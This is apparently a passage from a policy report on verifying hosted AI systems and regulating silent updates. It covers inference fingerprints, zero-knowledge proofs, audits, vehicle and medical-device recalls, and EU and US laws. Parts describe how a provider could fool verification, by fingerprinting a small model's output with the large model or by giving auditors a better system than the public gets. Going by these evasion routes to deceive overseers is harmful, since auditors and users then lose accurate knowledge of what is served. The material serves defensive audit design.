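A provider can also save a small trace of each calculation, which someone with a copy of the model can check later. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) takes this trace from the numbers in the model's last layer, just before it predicts the next token. For every 32 tokens, the provider keeps the 128 largest of these numbers and their positions. The largest numbers work best because rounding errors affect them least.

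TOPLOC finds a polynomial that passes through all 128 points and stores its coefficients. This takes 258 bytes per fingerprint, compared with 768 bytes for storing the numbers and positions directly. An answer of 1,000 tokens needs about 8 kilobytes of fingerprints.

The verifier checks the answer by running the prompt and the finished text through the model in a single pass, which is much faster than writing the text one token at a time. It then compares the 128 numbers. In the main setting, an answer fails if more than 38 of them differ in their exponent, the part that gives a number's rough size. Two further limits apply to smaller differences. TOPLOC made no errors in the researchers' tests. When the model and prompt were unchanged, runs on different chips and software had at most 28 exponent mismatches. Adding a short hidden instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67, and swapping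 the model produced at least 125.

Fingerprinting can miss some changes. A provider could generate the answer with a small model and then run the finished text through the large one to produce valid fingerprints. Slight further training and small prompt edits are also hard to detect, and fingerprints differ only a little between 8-bit and 16-bit precision. *DiFR* (2025) covers more of the process by having the verifier recompute the answer with the same random seed and sampling settings, so it can also reveal a changed temperature.

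Both methods require the verifier to have the weights and the full prompt. That suits open-weight models, but only a regulator or auditor whom the provider trusts with its secrets could check a closed model. Everyone else would have to trust that verifier. A fingerprint also covers only the model that wrote the text, not a separate classifier or the router's reasons for choosing that model.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

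A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) did this in *zkLLM* for language models with up to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). The provider first publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights without disclosing them. It can then prove that the committed weights produced a particular result from a particular prompt. If an auditor obtains such proofs during a test and the public later receives proofs for the same commitment, the auditor and the public have used the same weights.

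For LLaMa-2-13B, making the commitment took 986 seconds, but the provider has to do this only once. Proving the calculation for a text of 2,048 tokens took 803 seconds on one GPU, and checking the proof took about 4 seconds. Ong and colleagues wrote that zkLLM would take 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer, but they had mistakenly counted the one-off commitment once for every token.

Newer systems are faster. *Sable* (2026) reports proving times 40 to 64 times shorter than zkLLM's after adjusting for model size and text length. At that rate, the 803-second proof would take 13 to 20 seconds. Part of the gain comes from a faster GPU, and Sable does not yet hide the weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method with a weaker mathematical guarantee that commits to a whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds. zkLLM took 388 seconds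 to prove one on the same 7-billion-parameter model.

Rounding is a difficulty as well as speed. Most of these systems prove the computation of a version of the model that uses whole numbers, while live services use floating-point numbers, which round differently. In zkLLM's tests, using whole numbers hardly affected the quality of the model's predictions. But Song points out that the two versions can choose different tokens when the probabilities are nearly tied, and then an honest provider can't prove its answer.

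Song's system, published in November 2026, checks the live calculation instead and allows for rounding. The provider commits to its weights, hidden system prompt and sampling rule. After each answer, the system picks random parts of the calculation for the provider to prove correct. If half of the calculation is fake, 105 checks will almost certainly find a fake part. If only 1% is fake, all 105 checks will miss it about a third of the time.

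The default settings guarantee detection only when at least half of the computation or half of the tokens break the rules, which is enough to catch a provider that routes a whole request to a cheaper model. Stricter settings need more checks and more computation. One proof for a very small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, took 450 seconds of GPU time, so the method is far from routine use on a leading model. The first version also leaves out external classifiers, though Song suggests that providers could commit to those separately.

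| Method | What outsiders can check | Whom they must trust | Coverage beyond the weights | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content hash | The provider reports the same files as before | The provider | Only what is in the hashed files | Almost none |
| Public log | Which releases the provider has published | The provider, unless its servers also attest | Whatever the provider logs | Low |
| Attestation | Which software is loaded on the server | The hardware maker, and whoever reviewed the software | Prompts, classifiers and routers, if they run inside the TEE | 48 times a GPU's cost in one prototype, perhaps 5 times with newer chips |
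| TOPLOC | A known model and prompt match the answer's fingerprint | Whoever holds the weights and does the check | The full prompt, but not classifiers or routers | 8 bytes per token and one fast rerun |
| zkLLM | Committed weights produced the result | The mathematics and the code | Not hidden prompts, classifiers or routers | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens |

If every answer came with a proof of which model produced it, users could see when a router had sent them to a different model. They still could not tell whether the router applied the same rule to everyone, unless the provider also proved how the router made its choice.

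### When the provider knows who is testing

Without such proofs, an auditor has to send questions and hope that the provider treats them like anyone else's. A dishonest provider can exploit this by repairing only what the auditor tests, or by giving the auditor a better system than the public gets.

Researchers have studied the second possibility mathematically, mostly for audits of whether automated decisions are fair. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) considers a platform that knows what the auditor is measuring, shows the auditor a fair model, and afterwards switches to a more accurate but possibly unfair one. The auditor may choose each question based on earlier answers, and sometimes needs fewer questions if it knows what type of model the platform uses. The paper leaves open whether a practical audit can withstand this kind of manipulation.

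*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) assumes an even more powerful platform, which receives all the questions at once and can recognise every one as part of an audit. As a defence, it proposes that the auditor work out beforehand what answers an ordinary model would plausibly give. If a lender's model approved applicants whom almost any credit model would reject, just often enough to equalise approval rates, the auditor would have reason to suspect that the lender had adjusted its answers for the audit.

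These papers examine what a dishonest platform could do, without reporting that an AI provider has done it. They also assume that the auditor has announced itself. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers hosted language models, and its scenarios include benchmark evasion and randomised substitution. In randomised substitution, the provider sends only some requests to another model, so an auditor who collects a few answers may never receive one from that model.

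A provider can also fix only the answers to the tested questions without meaning to deceive anyone. An auditor who had rerun the Guardian's searches after Google removed its health summaries would have found the problem solved, although rewording the questions could still produce a summary. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the test questions regularly and keeping some of them secret. The design by Schnabl and colleagues enforces secrecy technically, so the provider never sees the questions.

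An auditor can check whether a provider gives auditors special treatment by sending the same questions through official access and through ordinary paid accounts, then comparing the answers statistically. The ordinary accounts should not be traceable to the auditor, and their requests should arrive without warning, spread over days and mixed with everyday questions. This method is less suited to detecting rare interventions that only certain topics trigger.

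An auditor with access to the provider's internal logs can draw a random sample of real requests and check which weights, prompt and classifiers handled each one. If 300 sampled requests all match the tested system, the auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of requests went elsewhere. But Anthropic expected its hidden safeguard on Fable 5 to affect only 0.03% of traffic. A sample of 300 would miss an intervention that rare about 91% of the time, and the auditor would need roughly 10,000 requests for a 95% chance of finding one. The provider also keeps the logs, so the auditor has to check that they are complete, for instance by sending requests from ordinary accounts and looking for them in the logs.

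A single inspection can't establish what the provider will serve the following month. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose levels of assurance that range from time-limited audits to continuous verification designed to withstand deception. For a system that changes every few weeks, continuing access matters more than a very thorough first inspection, because an auditor who can return without notice can check whether the prompt and classifiers are still the ones that were tested.

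### Permission to test

An auditor who uses an ordinary account has to accept the provider's ordinary terms. Abraham and Bucknall identify six providers whose terms may discourage outside testing. Only Cohere's terms mention benchmarking explicitly. The other five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) restrict the use of their services for competing products, which Abraham and Bucknall think could plausibly extend to benchmarking.

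That is a broad reading, since a university that compares models for a journal article is not obviously building a competitor. The study does not report that any of the five has used such a clause against academics. In its main example, Anthropic cut off API access for its rival OpenAI in July 2025 under a clause on competing products, and press reports at the time listed benchmarking among the concerns. Still, a small research group may not want to risk a court case over how far the clause reaches, and the possibility of losing its account halfway through a study could be enough to deter it.

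Abraham and Bucknall propose a safe harbour, a legal protection for people who benchmark AI systems in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. Longpre and colleagues had asked providers to promise similar protection, but a law would also bind those that refused. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a fixed period.

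Two of these conditions need care. A ban on commercial purposes could exclude professional auditors, who charge for their work. If testers had to notify the provider before they started, the provider could recognise their accounts and give them special treatment. A law could avoid this by letting testers give notice after collecting the answers but before publishing, which would still leave the provider time to point out mistakes.

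## How cars and medical devices handle remote updates

Carmakers and medical device makers can also change a product after a regulator has examined it. Their regulators have had to decide which changes a company may make on its own and which it has to report or get approved.

### Tesla's update for emergency lights

In August 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, began investigating eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas on Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system. In late September Tesla sent some of its cars an over-the-air software update that let Autopilot detect the flashing lights of emergency vehicles in the dark, alert the driver and change the car's speed. Tesla filed no recall notice with the update, and on 12 October NHTSA asked why, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. asks Tesla why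 it failed to file recall notices* (2021).

In US law, a recall starts when the manufacturer notifies the agency that a product has a safety defect. The manufacturer then has to repair the defect and normally has to write to the owners. The repair can be a download, so a recall doesn't always involve taking the car back to a garage, although that is what the word means in everyday speech. Tesla had already sent out its update, so the dispute was about the missing notice to the agency.

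According to a letter from NHTSA (2021), a manufacturer has to file a recall notice if its update "mitigates a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to motor vehicle safety". It has to file within five working days of when it knew, or should have known, about the defect.

Under this rule, the size of the change doesn't matter. A company can redesign the whole dashboard without filing anything but may have to file a notice for correcting one line of code. The same update can be either a repair or an improvement, and the company has a reason to call it an improvement. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla to assess whether the update would have changed the outcome of each crash already under investigation. If it would have prevented several of them, Tesla could hardly present it as just a new feature. The agency also asked for the dates of every release, the incidents that had prompted the update, and,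 if Tesla did not intend to file a recall, its technical or legal reasons.

### The December 2023 recall

The investigation continued for two more years. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use, and found 211 in which the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. For 109 crashes of this kind, it could work out how long an attentive driver would have seen the hazard, and in 59 of them it was at least five seconds. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) concludes that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers' attention on the road.

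Tesla did not agree with the agency's analysis, but decided on 5 December 2023 to issue a recall and filed the notice a week later. The recall covered 2,031,220 cars, nearly all of which were repaired remotely. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), which Tesla wrote, the repair began with software version 2023.44.30. It made the visual warnings more prominent, added checks on the driver and eventually suspended drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The report does not mention the 2021 emergency-light update, so it does not settle whether that update should have had its own notice.

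The recall created a public record of the repair, because Tesla had to report every quarter how many cars had received it. The number rose from 1,821,966 in the first report to 2,007,492 at the end of 2025, or 98.8% of the recalled cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Almost 24,000 cars still lacked the repair two years after the recall began.

In April 2024 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether Tesla's recall repair had worked, after finding 20 crashes that raised concerns about the repaired cars (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). Owners had to opt in to part of the repair, and drivers could easily reverse it. Tesla had also sent out further updates that seemed to address the same concerns, and NHTSA wanted to know why these were not part of the recall, much the same question as in 2021.

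Some repairs are made without a recall. NHTSA investigated Actually Smart Summon, a feature that lets owners move a parked Tesla with their phone, and counted 159 incidents, including 97 crashes, in millions of uses. Almost all the damage was minor, and no one was injured. Tesla sent out six updates in 2025 to improve how the cars detected blocked cameras and parking gates. The agency closed the case in April 2026, citing the low number and severity of the incidents, and Electrek confirms there was no recall. However, NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026) lists each update by number and date, and states that closing the case is not a finding that no defect exists.

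### Waymo, which owns all its cars

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, is a closer parallel to an AI provider because it owns the cars and updates their software itself, and its passengers only use the service.

A Waymo software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the company's cars predict what other road users will do. The cars already had a rule to avoid holding up priority vehicles such as buses. After the update, the software sometimes classified a car waiting behind a stopped school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. The rule had not caused this problem before. Similarly, a harmless-looking rewrite of Anthropic's sampling code exposed an older bug that same month.

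Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and updated every car between 5 and 17 November. The company decided to conduct a recall on 2 December and filed it on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains most of what an evaluator would want from a change record: the first and last affected releases, the cause, the date of the first known incident and the dates of the repair. However, Waymo filed the recall more than three weeks after the last cars were updated. The five-day limit did not prevent this delay because the period depends on when a company knew or should have known that it had a safety defect, and Waymo's safety board considered the matter only after the engineers had finished.

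A year later, in November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked, because most of the known school bus incidents had happened after the date Waymo said it was complete. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the Austin school district alone had documented 19 violations. Without the completion date in the public record, nobody outside the company could have known which incidents came after the repair.

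Another Waymo recall shows that a change can count as a recall repair even if it doesn't alter the driving software. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove slowly into floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit. That same day, the company used weather controls and new maps to restrict where and in what weather its cars could operate. It recalled 3,791 vehicles, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records the restrictions as an interim repair while Waymo worked on a final one. The equivalent for a hosted AI system would be adding a routing rule or safety classifier without changing the model's weights.

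### UN Regulation 156

In the US, carmakers certify their own vehicles. In Europe, an authority has to approve each type of vehicle before it can be sold, and a later update may mean that a car no longer matches what was approved. *UN Regulation No. 156* (2021), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), addresses this problem.

Under the regulation, manufacturers can use an identifier called the RXSWIN for the software relevant to a particular approval. The X stands for the number of the UN regulation concerned, so the software relevant to the steering rules has a different identifier from the software relevant to the braking rules. The manufacturer must keep a list of the exact software versions behind each identifier, with checksums or hashes, and be able to check that the software on a component matches the list. If a car does not store the identifiers, its software versions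 must be readable through a standard port.

Before an update, the manufacturer works out whether it affects an approval. One criterion on UNECE's list is whether the existing test results still cover the modified vehicle. If they do, the change is routine for approval purposes. The manufacturer still has to record the update's purpose, the systems it may affect and confirmation that it passed its checks. Users must get an explanation of what the update is for and how it changes the vehicle's functions, though one explanation can cover a group of similar updates.

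The rules define an update to include changes to configuration parameters, so they apply even when a manufacturer changes only a program's settings. An authority must also certify the manufacturer's process for managing updates, and each certificate lasts at most three years. The documents supporting an approval must remain available for at least ten years after production of the vehicle type ends. By comparison, OpenAI is retiring its first GPT-5 snapshot after sixteen months.

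### Approving a medical device's changes in advance

For many medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a new submission before the maker introduces a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Retraining an AI model can easily be such a change. A maker that wanted to improve its software several times a year would have to file repeated submissions.

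A predetermined change control plan avoids this. The maker describes its planned changes when it applies to sell the device, and the FDA reviews them along with the device. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022. The FDA's guidance on plans for AI-enabled devices, which it finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, divides a plan into three parts. The table applies them to an invented classifier that flags possible collapsed lungs on chest X-rays.

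| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain the classifier on images from new scanners. Its purpose and the patients it is for stay the same |
| Modification protocol | Have two radiologists label the new images. Test on 1,000 images that played no part in training, 400 of them showing a collapsed lung. Release the new version only if it finds at least 90% of the collapsed lungs overall and 85% on every type of scanner, and correctly clears at least 85% of the other images |
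| Impact assessment | Benefit: fewer missed cases on new scanners. Risk: more missed cases on old ones, which the separate limit for each scanner type should catch |

Suppose the current version finds 92% of the collapsed lungs. The retrained one finds 376 of 400, or 94%, and correctly clears 534 of the other 600 images, or 89%. But the maker can't release it under the plan, because it finds only 66 of the 80 collapsed lungs on images from portable scanners, or 82.5%.

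The maker retrains the classifier with more portable images and tests it on a new set. The classifier finds 70 of 80 cases, or 87.5%, and meets the other limits, so the maker can release it without asking the FDA again. The maker needs the new set because the first version was only two cases short of the limit, and anyone who keeps retesting on the same images could eventually pass by luck. If the maker also wanted to flag broken ribs, the device would have a new purpose and the plan would not cover the change.

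The plans are voluntary. An early one covered Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised the software in February 2020.

### How far the comparison holds for a chatbot

The limits in the X-ray example make sense because the classifier has a clear purpose. A collapsed lung is either there or not, and a test set can represent the patients. A general-purpose chatbot writes code, explains lab results and talks to people in distress, and no set of limits covers all of that. Pre-agreed limits protect people only from failures that somebody thought to measure. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o would have passed almost any plan agreed beforehand, since none of the evaluations in its launch process measured sycophancy.

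Single components, such as Claude Fable 5's biology classifier, are a better fit. The classifier has one job and two kinds of error, much like the X-ray software. A regulator and Anthropic could agree that the company may retrain it at any time, provided that each new version lets through no more of the dangerous requests in a secret test set than the version it replaces and stays below a set rate of false alarms. The same approach could work for a narrow product built on a chatbot, such as one that only explains blood tests. Agreed limits on known dangers would still be useful for new weights. They could have forced a decision about the August 2026 version of GPT-5.6 Sol before subscribers received it, because that version broke OpenAI's policies more often in long conversations about self-harm.

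Identifiers and records transfer more easily to AI products. An RXSWIN covers only the software relevant to one approval, and providers could similarly give the components behind a published safety evaluation their own identifier. It would change when the old results no longer applied, even if the model ID stayed the same, but not when the provider switched to a faster server. It would therefore trigger fewer new audits than a hash of the whole system. An inspector can read a car's software version from the car, but users of a hosted system would still need attestation or an auditor to check the identifier. Chatbots also usually reach the public without a regulator's approval, so someone would first have to decide which tested version to compare an update with.

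The threshold for a recall is harder to copy for AI products. NHTSA can weigh crashes and injuries, but it still found large gaps in what Tesla knew. Tesla's cars mostly reported crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes in the US. Wrong medical advice or flawed code leaves less evidence than a car crash, so a rule that applied only to proven serious harm would miss much of what goes wrong with chatbots.

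Recall law also treats the owner as the person who needs to know about a defect. Waymo owned every vehicle affected by the school bus and floodwater recalls, so the rules did not require it to send letters, and it sent none. An AI provider likewise controls the servers its models run on. If legislators applied the recall rules to AI unchanged, a provider would have to notify the regulator but not the people who had relied on the faulty answers.

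## Working out which legal duties a change triggers

Under US recall law, the main question for a carmaker is whether an update repairs a safety defect. A provider of a hosted AI system has no such single test. In December 2026, it may have to check one change against half a dozen laws, whose triggers sound alike ("substantial modification", "substantially modified", "significant changes") but cover different things.

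It helps to establish the facts in a fixed order:

1. Identify the product and each company's part in it. A chat app, an API and a tool for ranking job applicants can all run on one model and still fall under different rules.
2. Identify the layer. Some laws cover new weights much more clearly than a new prompt, classifier or router.
3. Describe the effect: which answers change, which risks rise or fall, whether the company's public statements are still true, and whether anyone has been hurt.
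4. Find out where the users are, and whether they are consumers or businesses.
5. For each law that covers this product in that place, check whether it is in force and whether the change reaches its trigger. Then work out what is due: a new assessment, an updated document, a report to an authority or a notice to users.

The fifth step needs a calendar, because several of the laws are only now taking effect.

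| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | EU duties for general-purpose AI models (models already on sale have until August 2027) |
| 1 January 2026 | California's SB 53, on the most powerful models |
| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission's power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models |
| 9 December 2026 | The EU's new Product Liability Directive, for products that reach the market after this date |
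| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act and the first parts of Illinois's SB 315 |
| 2 December 2027 | EU rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring |
| 1 January 2028 | Illinois's yearly independent audits |
| 2 August 2028 | EU rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

### High-risk systems in the EU

The strictest duties in the EU's AI Act concern high-risk systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring, education and credit scoring, and Annex I lists product laws, such as those on medical devices. A general chatbot normally falls outside both lists. But a company that uses someone else's hosted model to build a tool for ranking job applicants is the provider of a high-risk system.

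Before selling the tool, the company must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the tool meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. Under *Article 43.4*, the company must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. The Act defines this as a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. *Recital 128* gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example.

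A change at any layer, such as a new prompt, classifier or router, can therefore be a substantial modification if it makes the hiring tool too inaccurate or too hard to oversee. But for systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider described in its original documentation do not count as substantial modifications, much as under the FDA's change plans for medical devices.

None of this applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until they undergo "significant changes in their designs", which a recital of the original Act equates with substantial modification. Providers of systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A hosted system that changes every few weeks may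 soon lose the exemption, which gives its provider a reason to describe each change as minor.

The hiring company's tool may also become less accurate if the model's provider alters a router, even if the company changes nothing itself. Article 25 of the Act requires the company and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the company needs to comply, and the 2026 amendments added fines for breaching this duty. The company could use such an agreement to demand notice of changes in the serving layer. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think tank's paper on substantial modification, has separate cases for hiring tools, medical devices that work with other AI systems, and general-purpose systems that gain the ability to act as agents.

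### General-purpose models in the EU

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on what the Act calls general-purpose AI models. Their providers must keep technical documentation of each model up to date, including how they tested it and what they found, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. They must also keep information current for companies that build on the model, but the public has no right to see this information or the technical documentation.

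Stricter rules apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Their documentation must also describe, where applicable, how the software components fit together, so adding a classifier or router could require an update. Slightly changing a setting in an existing classifier probably would not, unless the documentation specified the old setting.

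A provider can retrain its own model many times without legally creating a new one. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat everything the provider does to a model after its main training run begins as part of the same model's lifecycle. The provider still has to document the model, but it doesn't have to start again as if launching a new product.

The guidelines apply a different test to companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company becomes the provider of a new model if, as a rough guide, the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that means more than 10²⁵. Abraham and Bucknall point out that this threshold mainly concerns fine-tuning. A new system prompt requires no training, so it could never reach the threshold, however much it changed the answers.

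The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, also from July 2025, is more specific. Companies that sign it promise to update their documentation for new versions of a model and to keep the old documentation for ten years after the model's release. For models with systemic risk, they also write a Model Report explaining to the AI Office why they consider the risks acceptable. They must update the report when they have reason to believe that a change has seriously weakened that explanation. If the change was deliberate, they must finish the update before releasing the change and include a dated changelog.

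This is the closest thing in the AI Act's framework to a rule about silent updates. It also covers changes to the serving layer, and the Code's examples include giving a model more tools or more computing power per answer. But the changelog goes to the AI Office, and the company has to publish only a summary, and only if one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. The Code focuses on four such risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and large-scale manipulation. A change that made medical answers worse would usually fall outside them.

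Signing is voluntary, and the European Union's 2026 amendments describe such codes as having "limited legal effect". A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

Providers of models with systemic risk must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Code's deadlines for signatories include ten days for a death and fifteen for serious harm to physical or mental health, counted from when they learn that their model was involved. The harm triggers this duty, whether or not anything had changed. A good internal record of changes would still help investigators, who need to establish early on which version the person was using.

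Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 2026 amendments widened the AI Office's authority over AI systems that run on a model from the same corporate group. The AI Office can therefore examine both GPT-5.6 Sol and ChatGPT, including the router and classifiers between them, though national authorities still oversee a few sectors.

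### Three state laws with the same gap

*California SB 53* (2025) applies to frontier models, defined as general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must add a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk. A system card can serve as the report, so if the August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 Sol counted as a substantial modification, the card OpenAI published that day could have met this duty.

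SB 53 does not define "substantially modified", so each large developer sets its own threshold. It must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how it decides when its models have changed enough to need a new report. Anthropic supports a similar rule, under which companies would update system cards for substantially modified models.

A new prompt, classifier or router probably does not trigger the duty, because the duty concerns the model, and SB 53 describes a model in terms of its training and weights. However, SB 53 also defines an "artificial intelligence model" as a "machine-based system" that produces outputs from inputs, which could describe the whole hosted system. A developer could also settle the question by including such changes in its own framework.

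The legal duties that apply to a classifier change depend partly on what the classifier screens for. Catastrophic risk means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes by an unsupervised AI, or an AI escaping control. If a large developer's framework relies on a biology classifier to prevent such an incident, weakening the classifier could breach the framework, which is a violation even if no new report was due. Leaving an outdated claim about the classifier online could also count as a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. These protections don't cover classifiers for self-harm or medical advice.

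The duty to report incidents is just as narrow. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but most kinds of incident qualify only if they involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. Lawmakers narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, although starting in 2027 the authorities will publish anonymized totals.

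The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of this, including the trigger for transparency reports and the provision that leaves large developers to explain when they consider a model substantially modified. It shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a company that only hosts or builds on other developers' models has no duties under the Act. A cloud company that added its own content filter to someone else's model would not need to report the change.

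Illinois uses the same trigger in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The act requires large developers to publish the summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format and, from 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), neither California nor New York requires such an audit.

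The auditor may see unredacted documents and must report material departures from the law. It could ask to see the year's model updates and check whether the developer had applied its own definition of a substantial modification consistently. That would expose a company that had ignored its own definition, but an audit could do little about a definition that was too lenient.

California also has two laws with a broader reach. One requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data. The State of California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) says in its summary of existing law that this duty applies again whenever a "system or service" is substantially modified. A new classifier or router could count as such a modification if it materially changed how the service performed. But the developer would only have to update its description of the training data, which might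 not have changed.

The other, SB 243, covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. Since January 2026 operators have had to maintain a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, refer users to crisis services, and publish details of the protocol. The law exempts customer service bots, among others, but it's less clear whether it covers a general assistant that many people also use for company.

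### Notice to customers and misleading statements

Duties under consumer law don't depend on which layer of a product changed or how much compute was used in training. Article 19 of the EU's 2019 Digital Content Directive covers digital services that a company supplies to consumers over a period of time. It applies to paid subscriptions, and to free services if the company uses customers' personal data for more than providing the service, as a chatbot provider may do when it trains on conversations.

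Article 19 allows a company to alter the service beyond what is needed to keep it in line with the contract, on these conditions:

- The contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it.
- The customer pays nothing extra.
- The company informs the customer clearly.
- If the change harms the customer's access to the service or use of it in more than a minor way, the company gives notice reasonably in advance, in a form the customer can keep, such as an email. The customer may then end the contract free of charge within 30 days, unless the company lets them keep the unchanged service at no extra cost.

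A repair that only restores what the company promised needs no notice under this article. Anthropic's correction of its 2025 routing error is probably an example, although the error itself may have breached contracts with consumers. OpenAI's accidental cut to Extended thinking in January 2026 raises the same question of breach. In a dispute over a continuing service, the company generally has to prove that it supplied what it promised. This helps consumers, who rarely have records of how a chatbot behaved a month earlier.

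The directive doesn't protect businesses. A hospital or software company that uses an API depends on its contract, so it may want the contract to guarantee notice of changes to classifiers and routing as well as weights.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their decisions. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. A silent update is therefore not illegal in itself, but it becomes risky when it makes an earlier promise false, such as a promise that the model behind an ID will stay the same, or when a company keeps advertising a protection that it has weakened.

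Fine print may not be enough to correct a misleading impression. Anthropic disclosed its hidden limits on Claude Fable 5 in the model's long system card, but that might not have been enough if the FTC had concluded that ordinary customers expected the model's best answer.

The agency is now examining AI companies under these general powers. CBS News reported in "FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents" (October 2026) that the FTC had demanded information about possible violations of consumer protection law and was said to be seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. A subpoena does not mean the agency has found a violation, but the agency can use it to obtain internal records of changes that no AI statute required the companies to publish.

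### Liability when someone is hurt

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable when a defective product causes death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, or some damage to property or data. It treats software as a product, including software that people use over the internet, but it doesn't require notice of changes.

Under the old rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. The new directive removes this defence for defects that come from software updates under the manufacturer's control. If a chatbot was safe at launch and a later prompt made it dangerous, the provider can't use the chatbot's condition at launch as a defence.

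A person who claims compensation must still show a defect, harm and a link between them, which is hard for an outsider to do. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that its product was defective. In very complex cases, the court may also presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. Detailed change records can hurt the company in such a case, but without them it may struggle to prove that its update was harmless.

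Some questions remain for the courts. The directive excludes mere information, such as the contents of an e-book, and a provider may argue that a chatbot's answer is information too. The directive also covers only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An older chatbot can come under the new rules if its provider modifies it substantially, for example through a change that raises the level of risk and was not foreseen in the original risk assessment.

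### A loosened self-harm classifier, law by law

Suppose a large provider launched a chat app in 2025 on a frontier model with the ID example-4. The app has a classifier that interrupts conversations about self-harm and shows a crisis line. Users complain that it also interrupts conversations about grief, so on 11 January 2027 the provider makes it less sensitive. The weights and model ID stay the same, and the provider announces nothing. In the provider's tests, the classifier now interrupts 30 of 1,000 harmless conversations instead of 80, but misses 40 of 1,000 dangerous ones instead of 20. If the app has 100,000 dangerous conversations a month, the classifier will miss about 2,000 more of them each month.

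The app has subscribers in Germany, California, New York and Illinois.

| Law | Does the change trigger a duty? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk rules | No | They have not started, and a general chat app is normally outside them |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Perhaps an update to confidential documentation | It depends on how closely the documentation describes the classifier |
| Code of Practice | Probably not | Self-harm is outside the four main risks, though the provider may have added it to its own assessment |
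| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | Probably not | The model is the same, and self-harm is not a catastrophic risk as these laws define it |
| California's SB 243 | Possibly | If the app is a companion chatbot, it still needs a working protocol and an accurate public description of it |
| Digital Content Directive | Probably a clear notice to consumers in Germany | The provider has changed the service for reasons other than keeping its contract |
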